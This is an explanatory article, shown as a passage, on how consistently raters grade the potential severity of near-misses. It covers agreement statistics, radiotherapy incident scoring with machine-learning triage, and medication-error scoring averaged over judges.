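# How consistently raters judge the potential severity of near-misses

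## Near-misses, potential severity and how agreement is measured

A near-miss, also called a close call, is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because someone stopped it or because of luck. Hospitals, airlines and industrial firms collect reports of near-misses, and many have a trained staff member grade each report by its potential severity, which is the harm the event could have caused. They often use the grade to decide whether to investigate. Since the harm never happened, graders have to imagine it, and two graders may imagine different things. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different raters, working independently, give the same grades to the same cases.

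Suppose a hospital doctor means to order 5 units of insulin for an elderly patient but types 50. The nurse drawing up the dose finds the amount odd and rings the doctor, who corrects the order. The patient gets 5 units and comes to no harm. A pharmacist and a ward manager, both experienced, then use the same report to judge the harm the error could have caused. The pharmacist decides the patient could have died, while the ward manager decides the patient could have spent an extra day in hospital.

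Both have read the report correctly, but they first differ over which safeguards they imagine failing. The pharmacist imagines that the nurse's phone call was never made and that the later safeguards failed too, so no colleague checks the syringe and nobody tests the patient's blood sugar until morning. The ward manager imagines only the phone call missing. On that ward a second nurse checks every insulin dose, and a routine test at midnight would have caught the falling blood sugar in time for staff to give glucose.

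They also have different patients in mind. The pharmacist pictures the frail woman in the report, who had eaten almost nothing that day, while the ward manager pictures a typical patient on the ward, reasoning that the same error could happen to any of them. They must also decide how far to follow the possible consequences. Low blood sugar is minor if staff treat it within the hour, but a patient confused by it could get out of bed, break a hip and die of pneumonia a month later. Each step is plausible, and nothing in the report indicates where a grader should stop.

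The size of an error also complicates grading. The Institute of Medicine's *Near-Miss Analysis* (2004), a chapter in an American report on patient safety, describes a study of medication errors in which modest overdoses led to harm more often than massive ones, because staff were more likely to give them. The size of the 50-unit dose makes it dangerous, but it is also why the nurse noticed it. A grader who considers what the dose would have done to the patient will rate it much more severe than a slip from 5 units to 8, while one who considers how much harm such slips tend to cause might rate it less severe.

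### Actual and potential severity

The definition of a near-miss is not settled. The Institute of Medicine defines it as an act or omission that could have harmed the patient but did not "as a result of chance, prevention, or mitigation". The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Glossary of Patient Safety Terms*, written for the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), also counts events that ended harmlessly by chance or through timely intervention. Both definitions include more than intercepted errors, which are errors that someone finds and corrects before they reach the person or system they would have affected. Under either definition, it would also have been a near-miss if the patient had received all 50 units and by chance come to no harm. Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024), in *Updating Eindhoven*, asked healthcare staff, regulators and people from other high-reliability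 industries what makes a near-miss, and found no clear agreement on its features or definition.

When an error reaches the patient and causes no harm, the grader can at least look at how the patient responded, but when a nurse catches the error before injecting the drug, the grader has to imagine what would have happened.

Actual severity is the harm an event caused. Raters can disagree about it, but they can consult evidence such as the patient's notes, a scan or the length of the stay. Potential severity is the harm the event could have caused, judged under a stated rule about what to imagine, and that rule strongly affects the rating. The VA uses one scale for both kinds of severity but has separate instructions for each. The National Center for Patient Safety's *Safety Assessment Code (SAC) Matrix*, as posted on the agency's website in 2009, directs staff to grade a harmful event on the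 patient's actual condition and a close call on the "most likely 'worst case', systems level scenario".

The severity scale has four levels. Catastrophic covers death, major permanent loss of function and a list of named events such as surgery on the wrong patient. Major covers a permanent lessening of bodily function, disfigurement or the need for surgery. Moderate covers a longer stay or a higher level of care for up to three patients, and minor covers events that require neither. Staff then pair the severity with one of four probabilities, from frequent (may happen several times in a year) to remote (may happen sometime in 5 to 30 years), and look up a score from 1 to 3 on a grid.

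Severity affects the score in that grid more than probability does. A catastrophic grade produces a 3 at every probability. A moderate grade produces a 2 if the event is frequent and a 1 otherwise, and no event's score changes between occasional and remote. So the pharmacist's insulin report scores 3 however rare such slips are, while the ward manager's scores 1 unless they are frequent. The score determines what kind of review the close call receives. In its glossary, the VA National Center for Patient Safety acknowledges that the classification "undoubtedly and necessarily" involves some subjectivity, but defends the code as a way to decide where to direct effort at the start. The details may have changed since the VA replaced its 2011 patient safety handbook in March 2023, a change noted in the VA inspector general's *Review of Veterans Health Administration's Multi-Tiered Patient Safety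 Program* (2023).

Much of the disagreement about potential severity comes from how raters reconcile "most likely" with "worst case". The worst outcome is the most serious one that could conceivably follow. A risk assessment form from Montgomery County Public Schools (2016), a school system in Maryland, uses this standard and grades hazards on the "worst possible consequence(s)". The worst credible outcome is the most serious one that a rater considers realistic. The most credible outcome is the one that the rater thinks likeliest, given that the error went through. For the insulin order, these might be death, a seizure with lasting injury, and a treated episode of low blood sugar with an extra night in hospital. A rater can take the VA's phrase to mean either the seizure or the extra night. A version of the code from Massachusetts, the Betsy Lehman Center's *Safety assessment code matrix*,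 replaces "most likely" with "reasonable" and gives the example of a suicide attempt interrupted by staff, which is catastrophic because the worst case is death. This example settles how to rate interrupted suicide attempts, but the new wording does little to resolve the insulin case, since the pharmacist and the ward manager both think they are being reasonable.

### Percent agreement and kappa

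To find out how often such differences arise, researchers give the same set of reports to several raters and compare the grades. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, give the conditions for a meaningful comparison. The raters must follow the same instructions and work independently of each other. The cases should be a random sample, or near enough, of those the scheme is meant for, and it should be possible to find similar raters elsewhere. A single grade that a committee agrees on through discussion therefore provides no evidence about reliability. Researchers can use the same method to measure intra-rater reliability, the degree to which one rater gives the same grades to the same cases on two occasions.

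Percent agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of cases that two raters grade identically. It is easy to understand and shows how often a colleague would have given the same grade. Its weakness is that raters can agree without judging the cases. McHugh (2012) recounts that the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960 because raters who do not know the right answer and guess will still sometimes match. If nearly all reports are trivial and both raters know it, they will match nearly all the time without reading any of them.

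Cohen's correction is kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa divides the agreement that the raters achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. It is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when agreement is at chance level, and negative when raters agree less than chance would predict.

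Take 100 near-miss reports that two raters grade as having either low or high potential severity.

| | Rater B: low | Rater B: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: low | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Rater A: high | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 + 4 = 88 of the 100 reports, so observed agreement is 88%. Now suppose each still called 90% of reports low and 10% high, but assigned the grades without looking at the reports. On average, both would say low on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of reports and high on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is the improvement over chance agreement as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Here it is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33.

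Agreement is even lower for high grades, which are the reason for grading at all. Rater A graded 10 reports high, and Rater B agreed on 4 of them. At least one rater graded 16 reports high, and for 12 of those, an investigation would have depended on which rater assessed the report.

de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, recommend reporting this directly, as what they call specific agreement. For the high grades the formula is twice the number that both raters call high, divided by that same figure plus all the disagreements: 8 / (8 + 12), or 40%. For the low grades the same calculation gives 168 / (168 + 12), or 93%. The pair of figures shows where the trouble lies, which neither 88% nor 0.33 does. De Vet and colleagues argue that a clinician with one patient in front of them needs this kind of absolute figure, and that kappa answers a different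 question, about how well raters can tell cases apart within a particular sample. That seems right for someone deciding what to do about a single near-miss. For someone choosing between grading schemes, both kinds of figure are useful, and a study that reports only kappa leaves out something its readers will want.

### Ordered scales and larger panels

Most severity scales have more than two ordered levels. Plain kappa ignores the order, so if one rater chooses "catastrophic", a second rating of "major" counts as complete disagreement, just as "minor" would. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near agreement and is the usual choice when two raters use an ordered scale.

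The analyst decides how much credit to give, and the choice can matter a good deal. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reproduce the grades that two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, gave to the records of 149 Winnipeg patients. The scale had four levels, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same level for 64 patients (43%), were one level apart for another 64, and were two or three levels apart for the remaining 21.

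Unweighted kappa for those figures is about 0.21. With linear weights, which give two-thirds of full credit for a gap of one level and one-third for a gap of two, it is 0.38. With quadratic weights, which give eight-ninths of full credit for a one-level gap, it is 0.52. The neurologists' judgements are the same in all three calculations. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless its weights are stated, and it is not comparable with an unweighted one.

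In the same data, the Winnipeg neurologist was also readier to make the diagnosis, calling 84 of the patients certain cases while the New Orleans neurologist called 44 certain. Some severity graders are likewise consistently harsher than others. Hayes and Krippendorff object that kappa bases its baseline on how often each rater uses each category, so it can come out higher when raters disagree systematically.

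Kappa can rise when one rater is consistently more severe than the other, even if the number of disagreements stays the same. Suppose two raters each call 20 of 100 reports high, with 10 in common. They disagree on 20 reports, and kappa is 0.38. If instead one rater calls 10 reports high and the other calls those 10 and 20 more high, they still disagree on 20 reports, but the second rater gives the higher rating every time. Kappa rises to 0.41. The increase is small, but anyone who wants graders to be interchangeable would want kappa to fall.

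Krippendorff's alpha avoids that problem and a few others. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is how often two grades would differ if they were drawn from the pool of all the raters' grades. It doesn't depend on which rater gave which grade, and in the example of the harsh rater alpha is 0.38 both times. For the 100 reports above, the observed disagreement is 12%. The pool holds 180 low grades and 20 high ones, so the expected disagreement is 18.1% and alpha is 1 − 0.12 / 0.181, or 0.34. With two raters and two levels, alpha is almost the same as kappa.

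Alpha is useful for messier data because it can handle any number of raters, any kind of scale, and cases that some raters skipped. Hospital and airline data often have such gaps, because busy people do not grade every report. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers used a four-step scale to judge how strong each of 40 newspaper articles made a political challenger look. They supplied only 159 of the 200 possible judgements, and alpha can use all of those that can be paired with another judgement of the same article. If the calculation treats the four steps as unordered categories, alpha is 0.48. If it treats them as an ordered scale, alpha is 0.76, because most of the disagreements were one step apart. As with weighted kappa, the reader has to know which version the researchers used.

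Some schemes have judges score severity as a number, say from 0 to 10. For these the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases. de Vet and colleagues give the underlying formula for a reliability measure of this type:

reliability = variance between cases / (variance between cases + error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the true severities of a set of errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and a judge's scores differ from them with a standard deviation of 1 point, reliability is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. The average of several judges' scores differs less from the true severities than one judge's score does, so it has a higher reliability. A reader therefore needs to know whether an ICC describes a single judge's scores or an average.

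Coefficients also differ in whether they count a constant difference between judges as error. If one judge scores every case exactly two points above another, their scores are perfectly consistent but never match. Hayes and Krippendorff reject the popular Cronbach's alpha (a different coefficient from Krippendorff's alpha) as a measure of agreement because it measures consistency rather than whether scores match. Some forms of the ICC, but not all, also ignore constant differences.

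### Case mix, labels and correctness

Kappas from different studies can't be compared directly to see which grading scheme did best, because kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the raters. de Vet and colleagues show this with two invented tables, modelled on a real study of joint damage, in which two rheumatologists judge 46 pairs of X-rays. In both tables they agree on 38 pairs, or 82.6%. In the first, about 80% of the pairs show the disease progressing, and kappa is 0.45. In the second, about 37% do, and kappa is 0.63. Kappa is lower in the first table because a more lopsided mix produces more agreement by chance, which leaves less room for agreement beyond chance.

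Percent agreement and kappa can move in opposite directions when the mix of reports changes, even if the raters' skill stays the same. Suppose that some reports do deserve a high grade, and that each of two raters recognises 80% of those and wrongly grades 5% of the rest as high, with independent errors. If one report in ten deserves a high grade, the raters will agree on 88% of reports, with a kappa of 0.46. Agreement falls to 79% if half the reports deserve a high grade, while kappa rises to 0.58.

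Researchers who study near-misses select their cases differently. One team may use every report from a given month, most of them trivial, while another chooses cases spread evenly across the severity scale. The second design tends to produce a higher kappa, regardless of how good the rating scheme is. When nearly all the ratings fall in the same category, kappa becomes almost meaningless. This happened in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* (2026), where eight raters agreed 97% of the time on one item, but a version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.027.

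Alpha and the ICC are open to the same objection, because both depend on how much the cases vary. De Vet and colleagues explain this with weighing scales: an error of half a kilogram hardly matters among adults who weigh from 50 to more than 100 kg, but it matters a lot among newborns who weigh from 1.5 to 5 kg. In the 0-to-10 example, reliability would fall from 0.80 to 0.50 if the errors were all mild and their true severities spread by only 1 point, even if the judge was just as careful. Comparing studies therefore requires checking the spread of cases in each, and it is better to use comparisons in which the same raters graded the same reports under two schemes.

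Many papers describe their coefficient with a verbal label, usually from Landis and Koch, who called a kappa from 0 to 0.20 slight, from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They offered these as benchmarks for discussing one example, and described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary". Other authors use different labels. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* compares the Landis and Koch labels with those of the statistician Douglas Altman, whose scale rates a kappa of 0.15 as poor instead of slight and one of 0.70 as good instead of substantial. The neurologists' agreement would be labelled "fair" with linear weights and "moderate" with quadratic ones.

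As the York text points out, how much agreement is enough depends on the use. The ratings of the 100 near-miss reports had a kappa of 0.33, which is "fair" on either list. If the grades only feed an annual count of serious near-misses, fair agreement may be enough, since both raters counted 10. If a high grade triggers an investigation, the other rater would not have investigated six of every ten reports that one rater sent for investigation.

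Tests of statistical significance do not help much here either. With enough cases, a study can show that almost any kappa above zero is unlikely to be due to chance. Hayes and Krippendorff consider that comparison irrelevant, because data with better-than-chance agreement may still be too unreliable to act on. They suggest choosing a minimum in advance and estimating the probability that the true value is below it. In their newspaper example, where alpha was 0.76, that probability was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and about 95% for a minimum of 0.80.

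Agreement also does not show that a grade is correct. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, distinguish reliability, which is agreement with another rater, from validity, which is agreement with a gold standard, an answer that everyone accepts as right. The pharmacist and the ward manager could take the same training course, learn to assume that the midnight blood test always takes place, and from then on agree that insulin slips are moderate. If staff actually skip the test one night in five, the two will keep agreeing on a grade that is wrong. A hospital could also get perfect agreement by ordering its staff to grade every dosing error as catastrophic, but the grades would then not show which errors to look at.

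Disagreement between raters is more informative than agreement about whether their grades are valid. If two raters apply the same rule to the same report and give different grades, at least one of them is wrong, so low reliability limits how valid the grades can be. High reliability removes that limit but doesn't show that the grades are valid.

No gold standard can exist for potential severity, because the event that would have supplied it did not happen. The nearest substitute is the outcome of similar errors that nobody stopped. That works only if near-misses and harmful events have similar causes and run a similar course. According to the Institute of Medicine, most safety experts have assumed since the 1930s that the causes are similar. The Institute found support for this assumption in research on railway accidents but did not consider it firmly established in health care. The overdose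 study gives a reason for caution. If staff catch massive overdoses more often than modest ones, the massive overdoses that reach patients are a small and possibly unusual group, and a poor guide to what the intercepted ones would have done.

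## Radiotherapy near-misses scored on a five-level index

Radiotherapy treats cancer with radiation, usually in a series of sessions called fractions. Before the first session, staff scan the patient in the treatment position (simulation), a doctor prescribes a dose, physicists and dosimetrists (treatment planners) plan the beams, and other staff check the plan. Many people can handle a case between an early mistake and the first treatment, so departments catch many errors in time and have many near-misses to grade.

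The radiotherapy department at the University of Washington in Seattle has published more than most departments about how it scores near-misses. Anyone involved in patient care can write a report in free text, and colleagues can add to it as they learn more. Every week a panel of physicists, dosimetrists, physicians and radiation therapists scores each report for potential severity. The department collected 7,094 reports from 2012 to 2020, with a median length of 44 words (Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports*).

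An earlier study of 1,897 of the department's incidents, *Targeting safety improvements through identification of incident origination and detection* (2016), traced where errors began and where staff found them. A third began in treatment planning, and 30% were found only during treatment delivery. The researchers divided the work into 103 steps and classed 35 as safety barriers, which are steps meant mainly to catch errors. Those barriers caught 46% of the incidents. Staff found the rest during other work, which makes it hard to judge what would have happened if they had missed them.

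### The near-miss risk index

The panel's scale is the near-miss risk index, which Matthew Nyflot and colleagues developed at the department. The department numbers the five levels from 0 to 4, as does *Are we making an impact with incident learning systems* (Kim, Ford and colleagues, 2017). The Radiation Oncology Incident Learning System (RO-ILS), a national reporting system in the United States, borrowed the scale but numbers it from 1 to 5, so a score of 3 means severe in Seattle and moderate in the national system. The criteria below are the national version's, as given in Ezzell's training slides, *Severity Metrics*.

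| Seattle | RO-ILS | Potential harm | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None | No risk further along the workflow; no bearing on patient safety or treatment quality |
| 1 | 2 | Mild | May raise the risk of other errors later; may cause distress or inconvenience but no other clinical impact |
| 2 | 3 | Moderate | Raises the risk of other critical errors later; temporary pain or discomfort; departure from best practice with no obvious clinical impact |
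| 3 | 4 | Severe | Limited barriers to prevent the problem; potential clinical impact that is not critical |
| 4 | 5 | Critical | Extremely limited barriers to prevent the problem; potentially critical clinical impact |

These criteria mix the harm an event could have done with the chance that the remaining safeguards would have stopped it. Clarity PSO's *Quarterly Report* (2016), which covers events in the national system, describes the score as reflecting both, along with the risk of further errors. The criteria give no rule for grading an error that could have killed the patient but still had several good checks ahead of it. Such an error would be at the top of the scale based on its clinical impact but lower down based on the remaining barriers.

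One of the Seattle reports shows the difficulty. A doctor had prescribed three fractions of a boost (an extra dose to a small area) to a patient's neck, but staff planned five. The therapists noticed the error before the patient arrived and before the physicists had done their check. Everyone was working to a deadline of less than 24 hours. The original severity score was 3. A rater who thinks mainly about harm has to decide what two extra fractions to the neck would do. A rater thinking about barriers might give a lower score because the physics check was still to come, or a higher one because a rushed check is more likely to miss the error.

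Mayo Clinic Arizona, where Ezzell works, records these judgements separately in a three-digit score. The first digit grades the dose difference or potential harm, the second the probability of recurrence, and the third how late staff found the error. Ezzell's example is 433, for a 30% dose difference that might recur in about 1% of similar cases and that staff caught at the first session before delivery. Two colleagues who disagree can see which digit they disagree about. Ezzell advises against multiplying the digits, because a serious problem and a trivial one can then get the same result. Scores of 511 and 151, for example, both give a product of 5.

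### How far individual raters agreed

*Interrater reliability of a near-miss risk index for incident learning systems* (Mullen, Nyflot and colleagues, 2016) is the most direct test of the index. Staff from the Seattle department scored 59 of its reports from 0 to 4. Beidler and colleagues, who later reused the data, give the number of raters as 28 in one place and 26 in another. They count 709 scores, or about 12 per report, so most raters scored only some of the reports.

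Krippendorff's alpha was 0.376, so the raters disagreed 62% as much as they would have by chance. Mullen and colleagues called this fair agreement, but it is well below the lower of the two minimums that Hayes and Krippendorff tried. Beidler and colleagues do not state whether the calculation gave partial credit for near agreement, so readers can't calculate from alpha how often the raters gave identical scores.

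Rating was in some ways easier in the study than in daily practice. The researchers had chosen the reports by hand and edited them for clarity, expanding abbreviations and correcting grammar. One report originally began "1 scf neck boost field was planned for 5 fx"; the researchers spelled out which field it was and added that the therapists had caught the error before the patient arrived. Raters working from the originals would probably have agreed less. But the weekly panel can discuss a report and use what colleagues have since learned, while the individual raters in the study had only the text.

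Mullen and colleagues also found that scores depended on the rater's profession and on whether the rater took part in the department's quality assurance and quality improvement meetings. Beidler and colleagues describe this as bias but do not report which groups scored higher or by how much. A department would need those details to decide how to respond. If one profession is consistently harsher by half a level, the department could adjust for that or give each panel the same mix of professions. If professions differ mainly on certain kinds of event, an adjustment would not help much, and each group may have information that the other lacks. For example, a therapist knows what tends to go wrong at the treatment machine, and a physicist knows what the plan check would catch.

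Some departments rely on individual scores more than Seattle does. *Improving Incident Reporting in a Hospital-Based Radiation Oncology Department* (Swanson, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2021) describes a department of about 50 staff that adapted the index so that whoever filed a report could score its potential severity. The chief of medical physics prioritised the reports daily before a committee analysed them. Monthly reports rose from an average of 1.8 to 9.3 during a programme that combined team training with the new reporting form. Letting staff score their own reports may therefore well be a useful way to get them thinking about near-misses, but an alpha of 0.376 is a reason not to let that first score decide which reports the committee sees.

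On the Seattle scale, Beidler and colleagues treat grades 3 and 4 as high severity and everything below as low. *Influence of planning time and treatment complexity on radiation therapy errors* (2016) looked for the causes of near-misses and counted only those graded 3 or 4. With such a cut-off, a disagreement between a 2 and a 3 can decide whether an event is included in the analysis.

### Missing detail in the reports

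Beidler and colleagues could not tell whether one report they quote deserved a 2 or a 3. Staff had used the wrong headrest for one fraction, which left the patient poorly positioned. The report gives neither the part of the body under treatment nor the number of fractions in the course. If the course had 30 equal fractions, the error affected about 3% of the dose, but in a course of three it affected a third. A headrest also matters more for a tumour near the brainstem than for one in the hip. Two raters who fill these gaps differently will give different scores even if they understand the scale in the same way.

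This kind of disagreement is easier to fix than a disagreement about what to imagine, since the department knows the treatment site and the number of fractions and could add both to every report. Those details would not resolve every disagreement, however. Liszewski (2020), in *A prioritization framework for the analysis of near misses in radiation oncology*, points out that there is often little evidence to link a failure in the process to the harm it might have caused. Even with full details of the headrest, a rater might not know how often a poorly positioned patient comes to harm.

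### The AAPM scales and the rule for near-misses

In 2012, the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) recommended two scales that exclude safeguards. The medical scale runs from 0 (no harm) through temporary side effects, hospitalisation and permanent disability to 10 (premature death). The dosimetric scale grades the dose error for any structure in the body as a percentage of the total prescription, in bands from under 5% to over 100%. RO-ILS uses shortened versions of both. On all of these scales, staff should score a near-miss by the harm, or the dose error, that would have occurred had it reached the patient.

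Ezzell's slides test trainees on the rule. A patient has cancer in her left breast, but staff simulate the right breast, and a colleague finds the mistake at the planning stage. The trainees choose from no harm, mild, moderate, severe and life-threatening, and the model answer is life-threatening. In RO-ILS, that level includes possible recurrence of a cancer that received too little radiation, and a full course aimed at the right breast would leave the cancer in the left untreated.

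The AAPM's rule gives no credit for the catch, so the grade is the same whether a colleague found the error at planning or a minute before the first beam. The near-miss risk index is less firm on this point, because the many checks between planning and treatment could lower the score. The AAPM's rule doesn't specify how much of the error raters should assume reached the patient. One fraction to the wrong breast would be a serious mistake but hardly life-threatening, so the model answer makes sense only if nobody notices for most of the course. A trainee who assumes that the therapists or the patient would notice on the first day has followed the rule but will still get the answer wrong.

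The dosimetric scale looks more objective because it uses percentages, but a rater needs the right numbers to calculate them. Suppose the patient with the neck boost was also due 25 fractions of the same size in the main course. The scale uses the total prescription, so two extra fractions on top of the 28 prescribed make an error of about 7%. The report mentions only the three boost fractions, and a rater who uses those alone gets 67%, which is two bands higher on the AAPM's scale.

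Two studies of RO-ILS suggest that problems like these are common. In *Inter-Rater Variability in Classification of Incidents in a New Incident Reporting System* (2015), three graduate students in medical physics independently filled in a copy of the RO-ILS form for the same 33 cases. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that calculates chance agreement as if raters chose every option equally often.

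| Question on the form | Kappa | Full agreement or full disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | 0.946 | All three agreed on 31 cases |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.409 | All three agreed on 14 cases |
| Potential future toxicity | 0.205 | All three differed on 16 cases |
| Dosimetric severity | 0.139 | All three differed on 13 cases |

The students nearly always agreed on the kind of event they were reading about. Their agreement on the severity of the dose error was little better than chance, despite the percentages. They disagreed completely on 23% of answers for cases from the source with shorter narratives, compared with 16% for the other source. The researchers suggest that longer narratives lead to more consistent answers. The headrest example fits this, but the cases from the two sources may also have differed in other ways.

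Three students are a small and inexperienced group. *Veracity of Data Elements in Radiation Oncology Incident Learning Systems* (Kapur, Evans and colleagues, 2016) reports a larger test, in which 48 volunteers from 21 institutions each entered the same 12 incidents into a test version of RO-ILS. The researchers had written ten of the incidents themselves and presented those in text and video. Mean kappa across the main questions was 0.659, much higher than the students' kappa. It was 0.781 for the type of event and 0.777 for the contributing factors, but only 0.326 for the likelihood of harm, the lowest of any question. Trainees agreed less than other groups, with a mean kappa of 0.463.

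In both studies, the same people read the same incidents, so a difference in case mix can't explain why they agreed on what had happened but not on how dangerous it was. The gap appeared both among students reading short narratives and among a mostly professional group given prepared narratives with video. Better reports and more experienced raters may raise agreement in general, but they don't seem to make raters agree as much about danger as they do about facts. Neither study separates near-misses from errors that reached patients, or compares raters with and without the AAPM's rule, so neither tests the rule's effect.

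### Training a model on the panel's scores

Because scoring takes experts' time and they still disagree, Beidler and colleagues tried to automate the first pass. They trained two kinds of model to pick out the reports that the Seattle panel had scored 3 or 4, about 16% of the total. One was a support vector machine (SVM) that used the words in each report but ignored their order. The other was BlueBERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, pretrained on medical abstracts and hospital notes.

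They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If one report is drawn at random from those the panel scored high and another from those it scored low, the AUROC is the probability that a model ranks the high one above the low one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On Seattle reports not used in training, the SVM reached 0.82 and BlueBERT 0.81.

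Beidler and colleagues compared the models with people on the 59 edited reports. They treated each of the 709 individual human scores as a prediction of the panel's score and got an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.85 for the SVM, 0.76 for BlueBERT, and 0.74 for a version of BlueBERT with additional training. With only 59 reports, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The human AUROC can look good beside an alpha of 0.376 because the two measure different things. Alpha measures how well individual raters agree with each other across all five levels, whereas AUROC measures only how well their scores rank the panel's high-severity reports above its low-severity ones. People would still put about one such pair in five in the wrong order. The comparison between people and models slightly favours the models, which can give finely graded scores, while people had only five levels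 and therefore many ties. Pooling the scores of harsh and lenient raters also lowers the human AUROC, because a lenient rater's 2 for a serious report may sit below a harsh rater's 3 for a minor one.

The models did far worse on reports from elsewhere. SAFRON, the International Atomic Energy Agency's collection, holds reports from more than 50 facilities around the world, and 571 of those reports have a severity label. On a test set of 115 of these, the Seattle-trained SVM scored 0.42 and BlueBERT 0.56. With so few test reports, each score has a margin of error of roughly ±0.11, so neither is clearly different from random guessing.

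The SAFRON and Seattle reports differ in language, equipment and length, and their severity labels also differ in meaning. SAFRON's labels run from "minor" through "potential serious" and "serious" to "critical". Beidler and colleagues counted everything above "minor" as high severity because that came closest to the Seattle scale. By that cutoff, 34% of the labelled SAFRON reports were high severity, about twice the share in Seattle. They note that severity scales weigh actual harm, possible harm and likelihood differently, so two institutions could score the same text differently. Some of the model predictions counted as errors on SAFRON may therefore be correct by Seattle's standards.

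Beidler and colleagues also blame inconsistent labels for limiting performance in Seattle, citing the alpha of 0.376. But that alpha measures agreement between individuals who worked alone from edited text, whereas a panel assigned the labels. Beidler and colleagues do not report how often a second panel would have given the same scores. The panel's scores must follow some pattern, because a model predicted new ones with an AUROC of 0.82.

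What the models learned depends on where that regularity comes from. Suppose the panel saw a hundred reports like the one about the headrest and scored half of them 2 and half of them 3, depending on who was in the room. A model trained on all of them would give each a score between 2 and 3, which is a reasonable summary of the panel's view. Random inconsistency tends to average out over thousands of reports. A model could then match the panel better than an individual does, because its scoring doesn't vary from day to day.

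Averaging the panel's ratings does not remove a bias that its members share. If the panel always underrated a certain kind of machine fault, a model would learn to underrate it too, and its ratings would be marked correct because the test labels come from the same panel. Models can also pick up cues that have little to do with harm. Beidler and colleagues note that a report's length appeared to be related to its severity. Staff may write more about events that worry them, and since colleagues can add text after the first submission, some of the length may reflect attention that a report has already received.

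The SVM's results support this concern. It ignores word order, so it cannot infer what would have happened if the next check had failed, yet it ranked the edited reports about as well as the staff did. Matching individual raters evidently does not require reasoning about potential harm. BlueBERT may have learned something closer to the intended scale. On 11 invented reports that Nyflot and colleagues had published to illustrate the index, it reached an average AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.67 for the SVM, though the sample is very small.

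Additional training on SAFRON's labels raised BlueBERT's AUROC on the SAFRON test set from 0.56 to 0.78. If staff reviewed the half of the test reports that the model ranked highest, they would find 31 of the 39 high-severity reports and read 27 that were not high-severity. If they reviewed only the top fifth, they would find 18 and miss 21. A few hundred local labels were enough to make the model useful on SAFRON, but the model also learned SAFRON's way of grading, including any inconsistencies in those labels.

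## Medication errors scored from 0 to 10 and averaged over judges

If one rater's score is unreliable, a department can average the scores of several raters working separately. Researchers who study medication errors have had a standard way of doing this since Dean and Barber (1999), in *A validated, reliable method of scoring the severity of medication errors*, worked out how many raters the average needs. They wanted to score severity without knowing the patient's outcome, which researchers who find an error on a ward often do not know. Researchers may also be ethically obliged to intervene, as Garfield, Reynolds and colleagues (2013) point out in *Measuring the Severity of Prescribing Errors*, and then there is no outcome to find.

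Thirty judges, health professionals from four UK hospitals, read descriptions of 50 errors and scored the potential outcome of each from 0 (no effect) to 10 (death). The researchers knew the real outcome of 16 of the cases but did not tell the judges. The judges scored 10 of the cases twice.

*Scoring medication errors using a new system*, a University of Bath survey form from a later test of the scale, gives examples of such descriptions. In one, a patient misses a single dose of a blood pressure tablet. In another, a patient prescribed 600 mg of lithium gets 1,200 mg once. A woman should have stopped receiving warfarin, which slows clotting, because a blood test was too high, but she gets it for three more days. Another woman is given 30 ml of a laxative by mouth instead of drops for her dry eyes. The form doesn't give a full medical history, and judges have to rate the potential consequences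 "for a typical patient".

That instruction settles which patient to picture, one of the questions the pharmacist and the ward manager disagreed on over the insulin order. Judges also have little need to imagine which safeguards might fail, because the Bath errors had all affected what the patient received. They still have to decide how far to trace the consequences and how much weight to give a terrible outcome that is possible but unlikely.

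### Separating the sources of disagreement

Scores vary partly because some medication errors are worse than others, which is the variation the scale is meant to capture. They also vary because some judges are harsher, doctors may judge severity differently from pharmacists, a judge may take an unusual view of one particular error, and the same judge may give the same error a 4 one week and a 6 the next. Classical reliability measures compare the intended variation with all the other variation combined. Generalizability theory extends them by examining each source of measurement error separately, as Bloch and Norman (2012) explain in *Generalizability theory for the perplexed*.

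The method starts with scores from judges who have each rated every error. Suppose the average over all judges and errors is 4, one overdose averages 6, and Judge A scores errors 1 point above average. We would then expect Judge A to give the overdose 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If Judge A gives it a 9 instead, the extra 2 points reflect how this judge sees this particular error, mixed with whatever happened to influence the judge that day.

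An analyst splits all the scores in this way and estimates how much each part varies. Invented figures show how the arithmetic works:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between errors | 4 |
| Differences in harshness between judges | 1 |
| Left over: a judge's view of a particular error, and chance | 3 |

Researchers can divide the last figure further by having judges score some cases twice. If Judge A gives the overdose a 9 again two weeks later, the extra 2 points look like a settled opinion, perhaps formed after seeing a patient die from that drug, whereas a second score of 7 would make them look like chance. Grouping the judges by profession shows whether doctors, nurses and pharmacists differ on average, and whether they differ mainly over certain kinds of error.

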